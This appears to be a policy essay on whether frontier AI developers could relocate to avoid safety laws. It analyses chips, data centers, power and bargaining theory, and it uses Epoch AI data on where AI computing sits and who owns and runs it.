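# Data Centers, Power and Chips as Limits on Where Frontier AI Can Be Developed

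## The claim that AI developers can leave, and the powers regulators have over fixed plants

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The companies that train them, called frontier developers, include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each needs data centers with tens of thousands of specialized chips or more, power that can reach a gigawatt (roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor), scarce researchers, and a lot of capital. Several governments have passed or proposed safety laws for these companies, and opponents often reply that the companies will move elsewhere.

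Factory owners have long made the same threat, but to leave they have to sell or abandon a plant, while software can be moved abroad in minutes. The harder a frontier developer's inputs are to move, the more it resembles a factory owner. A *fixed input*, or anchor, is something a developer needs and cannot move or replace quickly. *Leverage* is a government's ability to make a developer accept a rule because refusing or leaving would be worse for the developer.

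### Chips, clusters and the firms behind them

An AI chip is a processor specialized for AI computation, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Engineers wire thousands of them into a cluster to work on one job together. Data centers use different chips, so analysts often convert a site's capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. They also compare sites by IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling.

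During training, a cluster processes a vast body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took, according to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024). So the need for heavy infrastructure limits where developers can train the largest general models, but some models that might be dangerous can be trained without it.

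The finished numbers are the model weights, which their holder can copy like any other file. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests or do work. Inference clusters need constant internet traffic to serve customers, whereas training clusters typically read data stored on site, and this affects where each can go. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes training as far less dependent on location than inference, which works better near its users because distance adds delay.

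A cluster can involve up to three firms: the owner of the chips or the building, the operator that runs the site, and the tenant, which is the developer that uses the computing. Google fills all three roles at the data centers it builds for its own products. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic grew largely as tenants, with close financial ties to Microsoft and Amazon.

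These firms may answer to different governments. The host government is the one where the data center stands, and the home government is the one where a company is based. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, found that those without a US operator made up 52% of the total value. The US government might claim some authority over the other 48% through their operators, though it would probably have to negotiate that claim with the host government.

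### The claim, and the replies to it

The best-known version of the claim came in 2024, in the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety and security protocols. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer of OpenAI (2024), wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to "leave the state in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". Kwon also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who saw a real risk that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California". Fortune (2024) reported that the venture capital firm a16z predicted a chilling effect on AI investment and expansion.

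New York's RAISE Act, another bill on frontier models, met the same objection in 2025. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, warned that it "may lead to a flight of AI developers" from New York. In a letter published by the think tank R Street (2025), a group of trade associations made the milder prediction that companies might hesitate to deploy advanced tools in the state.

Developers have said similar things to national governments. During a British consultation on copyright, OpenAI wrote that investment in AI infrastructure is possible only where the law clearly supports technological research and development. OpenAI also wrote in that submission that companies decide where to train based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost and ease of compliance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article that attacks the idea of trading safety rules for speed, quotes this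 second passage. It also quotes Anthropic's warning to the US government that developers might be "forced to relocate overseas", though Anthropic was referring to a shortage of energy, not to safety rules. An adequate supply of electricity could presumably also keep a developer from leaving.

These are all forecasts by parties with a stake in the outcome. Kwon's letter contains no estimate of how many people would leave or what leaving would cost them.

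Two of the replies depend on the size of the market rather than on infrastructure. Wiener answered that leaving California makes no sense because the bill covered any company doing business there, as PYMNTS reported in *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Encode, an advocacy group that supported the RAISE Act, argued that companies stay in New York for its market and talent, and that opponents of three earlier New York measures had wrongly predicted that companies would leave. Both replies would be much weaker for a small country with few customers.

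The infrastructure reply starts from the fact that computing is physical. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield give four reasons why governments can regulate computing power more easily than data or algorithms. Computing power is detectable, because nobody can buy and power tens of thousands of advanced chips inconspicuously. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a government can stop someone from getting. It is also quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of companies (at some steps just one) making the chips and the machines that produce them.

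These properties show that a government can find and withhold computing power, but not that the computing power will stay in the country, which worries even people who favor regulating it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists "regulatory flight", the shift of activity to places with lighter rules, among its open problems. Heim, Fist and colleagues warn that rules adopted by one country alone, even the United States, could push cloud companies and their customers elsewhere. Large cloud companies already run data centers in many countries, and customers can use them remotely. As algorithms improve, any given level of capability also takes less computing, so over time only developers who want to stay at the frontier will depend on the infrastructure.

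### What "moving" can mean

People on both sides of this debate tend to use one word for three different acts.

The first is moving the head office. This is what Lofgren meant by incorporating elsewhere, and it may need little more than legal work and some new leases. It changes the company's home government and perhaps its taxes. The chips can stay where they are, but the move does not help against a law like SB 1047 that applies to anyone doing business in the state. Head office and computing can also be in different countries from the start, so the location of head offices is a poor guide to where the computing is. *Permission to learn*, a paper by the British think tank Onward that argues for looser copyright law, reports that London-based Stability AI has said it trains its models entirely outside the United Kingdom.

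A developer can also move computing work to another existing site. The data and weights are easy to transfer, but the developer needs a large enough cluster with spare capacity, and for a frontier training run there may be none. A small company renting a few hundred chips can switch providers with little trouble. The same law could therefore be easy for a start-up to escape and hard for a frontier developer, or the reverse if the frontier developer already has spare capacity in several countries.

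The third act is to place the next investment elsewhere, which is what a16z meant and what OpenAI meant in its British submission. The existing data center keeps running, and the company builds the next one in another place. This is the hardest kind of movement to observe, because it consists of data centers that are not built, and a company can always cite some other reason for its choice. It is also slow, because the new site cannot replace the old one until it has gone through its time to power, the period from a project's approval to its first running chips. A government that hosts a large cluster today may therefore have a lot of power over that cluster and little over the next one. Economists who study bargaining between states and investors have a theory about this difference.

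Withholding a product is different from relocating. A developer that refuses to release a model in New York moves none of its operations, and it loses the New York market.

Leaving a state is easier than leaving the country. A developer that moves from California to Texas stays under the same federal law and chip export rules, its staff need no visas, and it can keep selling to Californians. Kwon's letter was about moves between states, and Kwon proposed federal regulation, which would apply equally in both states. The letter is therefore weak evidence that a federal law would drive developers out of the country.

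Leaving the country is harder. The developer may need permission to take advanced chips along, and researchers may be unable or unwilling to follow. A developer that builds abroad to escape one government's leverage may also become subject to another's, since the host government may have legal powers to demand data or alter operations. Brookings warns that if much of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, host states could gain leverage that would be hard to undo because relocating is expensive. Some governments would surely offer light rules to attract the business, which Heim, Fist and colleagues compare to Ireland's use of low corporate taxes. They suggest that the United States and its allies could respond by refusing advanced chips to countries without adequate oversight, though this could hurt the American chip industry.

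### What a regulator can do to a chemical plant

A *site-based regime* ties permission to operate to a named physical plant that officials can inspect and close. A good example is *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), better known as Seveso III after the Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. Britain implemented it through the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations, which it kept after leaving the European Union.

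The directive applies wherever dangerous substances may be present above set quantities. The European Commission describes two tiers, with stricter duties for the upper one. For chlorine, the lower tier begins at 10 tonnes and the upper at 25, so a plant built to hold 30 tonnes would fall in the upper tier.

The operator must first notify the authority a reasonable time before construction or operation begins. The notification identifies the operator, the address, the substances and their quantities, and the surroundings. The operator must then submit a safety report, also before start-up, showing that it has worked out how a major accident could happen and has taken the measures needed to prevent one or limit the damage. The authority examines the report, sends the operator its conclusions, and can at this point forbid the plant to open.

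The authority inspects plants once they are running. It inspects upper-tier plants at least once a year, unless it has systematically assessed the hazards of the sites it oversees and set another interval. The European Parliament and Council also required that inspections not depend on receipt of the safety report, so an operator cannot keep inspectors away by filing late.

Article 19 of the directive requires the state to prohibit use of a plant, or the part concerned, if the operator's measures against major accidents are "seriously deficient". It also allows the state to do so if the operator has failed to submit the notification, reports or other required information on time. In either case, the authority does not have to wait for an accident or prove that one is imminent. The operator can appeal.

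These powers work because the tanks and pipes stay where they are. A shutdown order still applies if the company moves its head office or sells the plant, and the operator loses money every day the plant stands idle.

Like the chlorine plant, a data center is large and expensive, and officials can find it. But shutting a chlorine plant also stops the hazard from spreading, whereas a model trained at a closed data center may already be running in other countries. Article 19 also targets the operator, which at a chemical plant is normally the firm that creates the danger. At a data center, the operator may be a landlord who cannot see what the tenant is computing. Heim, Fist and colleagues would have cloud companies, as landlords, keep records on their customers, verify what they do, and cut off those who break the rules. They concede that a cloud company with a financial stake in its tenant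 has a strong incentive to collude in false reporting.

### What the leverage would enforce

The rule at stake in most of these debates concerns a developer's *safety framework*. The developer writes this document to set out which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for, what results would worry it, and what precautions it would then take. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on such frameworks and on incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

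California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley. The attorney general can seek civil penalties for noncompliance, and the law protects whistleblowers, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025).

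The operator of a chlorine plant writes its own safety report, just as an AI developer writes its own safety framework. But under the EU's Seveso III directive, the authority can find the report inadequate and keep the plant shut. California's SB 53 gives no official a comparable power to reject a framework and stop a training run.

Newsom proposed going further in November 2026. His plan would set baseline safety standards, require independent auditors, and cut the deadline for reporting most safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). The state could also order an emergency shutdown, but only if an AI system posed an imminent danger that its developer had proved unable or unwilling to contain, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (2026).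 That power is much narrower than the one in Article 19, under which a missing document can be enough.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closer to the Seveso sequence. It proposes that developers notify the government before a frontier training run, give it information about their security, report large data centers, and share the results of safety tests. Only participants would get the newest chips, so a developer that refused could not buy them, but the government would not order its existing sites to close.

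Whether developers would accept rules of this strength or leave is partly a factual matter, and eight kinds of evidence bear on it.

| Evidence | Question it can help answer |
|---|---|
| Theory of bargaining between governments and investors | Why does an asset that cannot move give a government leverage, and for how long? |
| Satellite images, permits and ownership records | Where is AI computing, and who owns, operates and rents it? |
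| Cost models | How long does a replacement site take, and what does the delay cost? |
| Engineering experiments | Can a developer spread one training run over several sites? |
| Export controls on chips | What did developers do when a government cut off their supply? |
| Records of researchers, capital and head offices | Which companies have left, and what did they take with them? |
| Local cases | How far do land, grid connections and on-site power restrict the choice of site? |
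| Legal texts | Does authority over a site reach the model trained or run there? |

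## Theory: why an asset that cannot move gives a government leverage

### The obsolescing bargain

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon published *Sovereignty at Bay*, a book about conflicts between multinational companies and the countries they invest in. It described the *obsolescing bargain*, in which a company gets good terms before it builds, but the terms get worse once it has spent its money on something it cannot move.

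*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how bargaining power shifts from a company to the host government. At first the company can choose among several countries, and it may have skills the host country lacks, so the government has to offer incentives. Once the company builds, it owns equipment that it cannot take away, and the government can treat that equipment as a hostage. The government also tends to become less satisfied with the deal, particularly if the project earns more than anyone expected and the profits go abroad. Local firms may also learn enough to take over the project. The government then demands more, from higher taxes up to expropriation.

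The theory fits the wave of nationalizations in the early 1970s, though some companies did much better than others. When Chile nationalized its copper mines, the American company Kennecott, which had allies in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing. In Canada, oil companies could not move their oil fields, but they defeated the National Energy Program by enlisting the US government, moving drilling rigs out of the country and canceling new investments. An AI developer might similarly move its chips abroad and build its next data center in another country.

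The theory does less well outside mining and oil. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Bargaining power explained how companies and governments dealt with each other, but it did not shift steadily toward the government. Where technology kept changing and companies integrated their operations across borders, companies lost bargaining power very slowly, and could even gain it over time.

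AI seems closer to Kobrin's fast-changing industries than to copper. A mine can keep producing copper after the foreign company leaves, but a data center falls behind the frontier unless someone keeps installing new chips. A host government that wants to stay at the frontier therefore needs the developer, or another like it, to keep investing. But the governments Vernon described wanted a larger share of the profits, and a safety regulator may be asking for something that costs the developer much less.

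### Exit and voice

The usual terms for what a dissatisfied company can do come from Hirschman (1978), *Exit, Voice, and the State*. *Exit* means taking its business elsewhere, and *voice* means staying and complaining in the hope of improvement.

Writers have long linked exit to movable property. Montesquieu welcomed the bill of exchange, an early way to send money abroad on paper, because rulers who could no longer seize wealth at will had to govern better. Adam Smith observed that a landowner is tied to one country, whereas the owner of capital is "properly a citizen of the world" and will move it to escape a burdensome tax.

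Hirschman was less enthusiastic about capital's ability to leave. By the 1970s, capital often fled when a government tried to tax the rich or introduce social reforms, and the threat of flight could amount to a veto. Hirschman thought this threat was weakest in the largest and most powerful countries, where capitalists feel they have nowhere else to go and so use "voice", his term for trying to influence public opinion and policy. If he was right, heavy lobbying against an American AI bill is at least consistent with developers finding it hard to leave.

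### Specific assets

The economist Oliver Williamson studied a similar problem in contracts between firms. He called an asset *specific* if it would lose much of its value when put to another use or transferred to another user. A factory next to its only supplier is specific to its site, a machine that makes one customer's parts is specific in its design, and a worker's knowledge of one firm's methods is specific to that firm. After one side has paid for such an asset, the other side can demand better terms because the asset is worth much less elsewhere. Vernon's hostage is also a specific asset, but the other side is a government.

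If costly plants make companies hard to move, industries with such plants should respond less to regulation. Ederington, Levinson and Minier tested this in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), using data on 382 American manufacturing industries from 1978 to 1992. They examined whether an industry's net imports, as a share of its shipments, rose when its pollution-control costs rose relative to its spending on materials. On average they found no clear effect. They then accounted for three things that make an industry hard to move: transport costs, the cost of its plants, and the benefit of being near similar firms. For an industry of middling mobility, each extra percentage point of pollution costs went with a 0.96-point rise in net imports. The rise was 0.2 points for a much less mobile industry and 1.5 for a much more mobile one. (The article's text calls these changes decreases, but its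 coefficients show increases.) When they tested all three measures together, only the effect of plant costs remained statistically significant. The most polluting industries also tended to be hard to move, which may be why earlier researchers found little sign of industries relocating. The review *Pollution Havens* (2022) lists this paper among four studies that all find that stricter American policy raises net imports. But trade figures do not show whether any factory moved. Pollution control also cost these industries only about 1% of what they spent on materials, so the result is a poor guide to rules that cost far more.

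### The developer's choice as an inequality

Suppose a government tells a developer to follow a new rule or stop using its data center. The developer complies if

C < R + (V × T) + S

Here C is the cost of the rule. R is the cost of moving out, including removing and shipping the chips and ending contracts early. V is the value the developer loses each month without the computing, and T is the number of months it needs to replace the site. S is the part of the site's value that the developer cannot recover by selling or leasing it.

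C should include only the costs that leaving would avoid. C is therefore zero for a rule like California's SB 1047, which would have covered any company doing business in the state. If the company would move to a country with a rule half as expensive, C is half the cost of the original rule.

The right-hand side changes a great deal once the developer has built.

| Term | Before construction | After construction |
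|---|---|---|
| Removal cost (R) | Close to zero | Removing and shipping chips, ending contracts |
| Value lost while replacing the site (V × T) | Only the extra delay from using the second-choice site | The whole period needed to find or build an equivalent site |
| Unrecoverable site value (S) | Design work, deposits, perhaps some land | Building, cooling and grid connection, minus what a buyer or tenant would pay |

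Invented numbers can show how much construction raises the cost of leaving, though realistic values have to come from cost models. Suppose a month of computing is worth $100 million to the developer, and complying with the rule would cost it $1 billion. Before construction, switching to the second-choice site means a three-month delay, so leaving costs about $300 million and the developer goes elsewhere. After construction, a replacement takes 24 months. Leaving then costs $3.5 billion: $2.4 billion in lost computing, $200 million for removal and $900 million in lost site value. The developer therefore stays and complies.

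A developer can anticipate this. Before it builds, it can ask for a contract that limits later rule changes, or spread its computing over several countries so that T is short everywhere.

The inequality also assumes that a developer that refuses the rule loses its computing at once. A developer can instead obey while it builds a replacement abroad, and then leave. It then lives under the rule for T months instead of going without computing for that time. By the time it leaves, its old chips have lost much of their value anyway, so S is smaller too. So a government has the most leverage over what a developer does in the next year or two, and less over where it will be in ten years.

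### A refinery and a data center

A refinery, for example, has a high S. Like the chlorine plant, it cannot move, and the company that runs it usually owns it. Engineers often design refineries for particular kinds of crude oil, and few buyers will want one that a regulator has closed.

This argument applies in part to a data center. The owner cannot move the building, cooling system or grid connection, but can move the chips, although taking them abroad may require an export license.

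The bigger difference is that a data center can change users without moving. The same cluster can train one developer's model this month and a competitor's the next, with some changes to the software. In 2024, most AI development ran on chips that the user rented rather than owned, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues.

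A government can bar an AI developer from a site the developer rents, or it can close the site to everyone. If it bars only the developer and computing is scarce, the owner can re-let the site quickly and may lose very little, though ownership records would be needed to show how often this happens. If it closes the site, the owner has an expensive building that earns nothing. The developer loses its computing in both cases, but beyond that it loses only what it has prepaid or still owes on the lease. Closing the site may therefore hurt the owner more than the developer, even if the developer broke the rule.

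I think the re-letting objection is right about S, but it leaves out T. The shortage that lets the owner find a new tenant also makes it hard for the old tenant to find a new site. When computing is plentiful, the tenant can move in weeks and the owner has trouble re-letting. So a government can still have a lot of leverage over a developer that rents, provided the market is tight and the developer has no spare capacity elsewhere. It has more leverage over a developer that owns its data centers, because that developer would also lose the value of the site by leaving, as a refinery's owner would, though it could recover some of that value by letting the site if the government allowed it.

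### Why a government may not use its leverage

The inequality describes only the developer's side. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) adds the government's side by modeling Hirschman's idea as a game.

The game starts after a government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen. The citizen can leave and receive E, accept the loss and receive 0, or complain, which lowers the citizen's payoff by c. If the citizen complains, the government either gives the thing back or ignores the complaint, and a citizen it ignores then either leaves or stays. The government values the citizen's staying at L.

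The solution starts from the last choice. If E is zero or less, the citizen will stay whatever happens, so the government can ignore the complaint. If E is positive but L is 1 or less, the government would rather keep what it took and let the citizen go. It gives way only if E is positive and L is greater than 1, meaning the citizen can credibly threaten to leave and the government values the citizen's staying more than what it took. Even then, a citizen with a very attractive exit may leave without complaining.

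This applies to AI if the cost of the rule replaces the thing taken. E is then positive when leaving costs less than complying, i.e. when the inequality above fails. L is what the government would lose if the developer left, such as tax revenue, jobs or its agencies' access to the best models.

Hirschman expected people to use voice when they cannot leave, but in Clark and colleagues' game a complaint has no effect unless the person making it could leave. However, the game omits much of what lobbyists do, such as giving money to campaigns or telling legislators things they did not know, and a company that cannot leave can still do both.

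In a longer version of the game, the government first decides whether to take anything from the citizen. If it depends on a citizen who could leave, it never takes anything, so the citizen has no reason to complain or leave and an observer sees no sign of the citizen's power. A legislature might likewise drop an AI rule before drafting it because it fears losing developers, and a count of threats and departures would miss this.

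In the game, a government can impose a loss even on someone it depends on, if that person is stuck. But a developer is stuck only with the sites it has already built, and most governments that host one data center want another. Eden and colleagues note that governments have largely moved from restricting foreign investors to courting them, and that cities compete in "locational tournaments" to attract new projects. Rich home countries face the same pressure. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000), a review of Vernon's work, describes his later concern that European and Japanese multinationals were becoming more mobile and threatening to leave home unless they got more privileges.

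A government's dependence on a company can also grow after construction, which is the opposite of what Vernon expected. A study of carmakers in Mexico, which Eden and colleagues summarize, found that the government's bargaining position was strongest when the companies wanted to enter the Mexican market. Once the companies had close ties with local suppliers and buyers, they became harder to pressure. A town that relies on one data center for much of its tax revenue could lose leverage in a similar way.

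Local and national governments may also want different things. Bhaumik, Estrin and Narula (2023), in *Integrating host-country political heterogeneity into MNE–state bargaining*, argue that research on bargaining between multinationals and states should pay more attention to differences in host-country politics. A county that collects property tax from a data center has a reason to resist a closure order, even if the national safety agency that issued the order would lose nothing from the closure.

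### Which properties of computing power depend on location

Sastry and colleagues, like Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, argue for regulating AI through its hardware because computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. Each of these four properties relates to location differently.

Large data centers are hard to hide because they draw so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling, according to Sastry and colleagues, and today's largest clusters draw far more. Someone could still hide one underground or inside another industrial plant. Finding a data center also does not reveal which models run there, so a regulator would need reports from the owner to learn that. A government can detect a data center in another country about as well as one at home, so detection alone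 does not give it the power to close the site.

Excludability depends partly on location. Only one user can use a given share of a chip's capacity at a time, and whoever holds the chip can cut that user off, by unplugging it if necessary. A government can give orders to anyone holding chips on its territory, and a site-based regime would depend on this power. But a manufacturer can also exclude a developer by refusing to sell it chips, wherever the developer wants to build.

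How well chips can be measured depends little on where they are. Inspectors can count them and look up their speed and memory the same way in Texas as in Norway. They may need access to the building to check the count, but a developer does not, in principle, escape measurement by moving.

The leverage that comes from the concentrated chip supply chain depends on where the suppliers are, so a country that only hosts data centers gets none from it. Sastry and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, that Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-center GPUs, and that the Dutch company ASML made all the extreme ultraviolet machines TSMC relies on. Governments with power over these companies can put pressure on a developer even in a country where they have no authority over any data center.

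Control over chip supply mainly affects T in the inequality. If a developer leaves and cannot get permission to buy new chips or take its old ones, it may wait years for an equivalent cluster, even if it has land, power and an empty building ready.

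## Satellite images, permits and ownership records: where AI computing is

A government's leverage over a developer depends on which data centers the developer uses, who owns them, and how much computing the developer would lose if one closed. Developers rarely publish this information, so outsiders have to work it out from satellite images, permits and company filings. The most detailed public database of this kind comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

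### From a satellite image to a count of chips

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts usually hear of a site through the news, a company announcement or another database, and then look for it in satellite images. Large cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. For example, when the analysts read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for cleared land. They recognized the buildings because Amazon had built similar ones in Indiana.

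Permits provide some of the details that satellite images don't show. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may give the address, the owner, the number of buildings planned and the size of each generator.

The next step is to estimate power. Almost all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so the cooling equipment gives a good idea of how much power they can draw. The analysts count the cooling units and estimate the capacity of each from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. Then:

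IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, which have a combined cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW) according to the model. A permit lists the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 MW. The cooling capacity should lie between the building's IT power and its total power, which Epoch assumes is 1.2 times IT power at Google's sites. The building's IT power is therefore probably between 175 and 210 MW.

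The analysts then work out which chips the site contains. If nobody has disclosed this, they assume the owner installed what it was buying about three months earlier. To get the number of chips, they divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. To convert this number to H100-equivalents, they multiply it by the chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which most frontier training runs use, and divide by the H100's.

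Researchers can sometimes start from the chips instead, which is more reliable. Elon Musk disclosed which chips were in Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that now belongs to SpaceX. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the site had 150,000 H100 chips and 50,000 H200s in February 2025. Both chips have the same speed on this measure, so the total was 200,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch put the site's IT power at 278 MW, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. That summer the company added 30,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, each equal to about 2.5 H100s, which brought the site to 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 MW.

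Epoch also estimates that an AI data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. For Colossus 1, at 0.34 gigawatts, that comes to $12.9 billion. About two-thirds of this pays for servers and networking equipment, which the owner could in principle move elsewhere. The rest pays for construction, land and utility works.

### Errors and gaps

Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site listed at 1,000 MW, that means a range of about 710 to 1,400 MW. The analysts can also misread images. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1,500 MW for a single building, which they realized was far too much for its size. The cooling model does not work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

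The database is also incomplete. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The first version covered 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch mostly includes sites that opened in 2024 or later, and adds planned sites only once construction has begun. Small sites are easy to miss, and many local governments, particularly outside the United States, do not put permits online. A hidden site big enough for a frontier training run seems less likely than many small ones, but the database cannot rule it out.

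### The largest sites

The largest data center in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (updated November 6, 2026) was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site in Memphis, had about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824 MW.

This order was uncertain. Epoch counted New Carlisle's two newest buildings from October 19, a date it estimated with a rule of thumb for how long a building takes to start up once it has a roof. The latest satellite image in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* was from June. Without those two buildings, the site would have had 910 MW and come second. The gap between the sites is also smaller than the margin of error, a factor of 1.4, which gives New Carlisle a range of 741 to 1,452 MW and Colossus 2 a range of 676 to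 1,324 MW.

By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which moved the site into first place. The table shows this later ranking and the users Epoch lists for each site.

| Site | State | Owner | Users | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceX | SpaceX, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
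| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The Abilene data center has less power than the one in New Carlisle, Indiana, but more computing capacity, because its chips do more computation per watt than the Amazon chips used there.

The ranking also depends on what counts as one site. Epoch groups buildings that have the same chip owner or operator and are less than about 10 kilometers apart. *Data Centers 2026*, by Data Center Richness, explains that the research firm SemiAnalysis groups Google's campuses by metropolitan area. This puts Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus at the top. A law that applied only to sites above a certain size would face the same problem, since a company could try to stay under the threshold by splitting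 a large site into smaller ones.

The five largest sites are in five different states and account for 28% of the 15.7 gigawatts that Epoch tracks. Texas has the most tracked sites, with 15 of the 99, followed by Ohio and Virginia with seven each. So no single state government could close more than a modest part of the industry, although it might close a large part of one company's computing. The federal government has authority over all five of the largest sites.

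### National shares

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the newest estimate of how AI computing divides between countries, dated October 2026 and based on customs records. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. People still often quote 2025 figures of about 75% for the United States and 14% or 15% for China, such as those Epoch AI gave in May of that year. Those figures come from a list of known GPU clusters, and the two methods are too different to conclude that either country's share fell.

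China's share is the less certain of the two. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the cluster list, treated its Chinese figures as lower bounds because it covers only verified systems and China discloses little. Chinese companies owned an even smaller share, just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 4% of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so smuggling could account for much of the difference between 5% and 10%. Counts of chips inside China also leave out the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

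Counts of data centers are a poor substitute for satellite images, permits or ownership records. Stanford HAI reports that the United States has 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, but most data centers do ordinary work such as hosting websites and storing files.

A national total is also a poor guide to where frontier developers can work, because most AI computing probably does not go to them, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A country could have a small share of the world's chips and still host a frontier developer if most of those chips were in one place. The United Arab Emirates may soon be an example. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's Stargate site there, which the Emirati company G42 owns, would reach 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. No site is that large today. If the project stays on schedule,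 OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, will have one of its largest clusters under a foreign government's jurisdiction.

### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of Huawei's main AI sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists it at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The analysts had little paperwork, so they looked for signs that buildings were running, such as water vapor above the cooling towers, blurred colors where fans were turning, and cars parked outside.

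Epoch found that Horinger had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. At the time, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the Memphis site at 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger's share of the power was higher, at 18%, because its Huawei chips do about 40% as much work per megawatt as the Nvidia chips in Memphis. With the later figure for Colossus 2, Horinger's share of the computing drops to about 5%.

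A frontier site evidently needs good chips as well as land and electricity. But the comparison covers only two sites, not their countries as a whole. In Epoch's June 2026 list, Alibaba's Zhangbei site has about 130,000 H100-equivalents, well above Horinger. China could also run one job across several sites, if the engineering allows it.

### Who runs data centers outside the United States

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, by Aris Richardson and colleagues, looks at operators instead of buildings. The researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", and they checked every entry by hand. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion in existing and planned investment. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. Few projects disclosed their chips, so the researchers used investment as a rough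 measure of computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Local company (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fairly few projects, but theirs are worth about four times as much on average as the rest.

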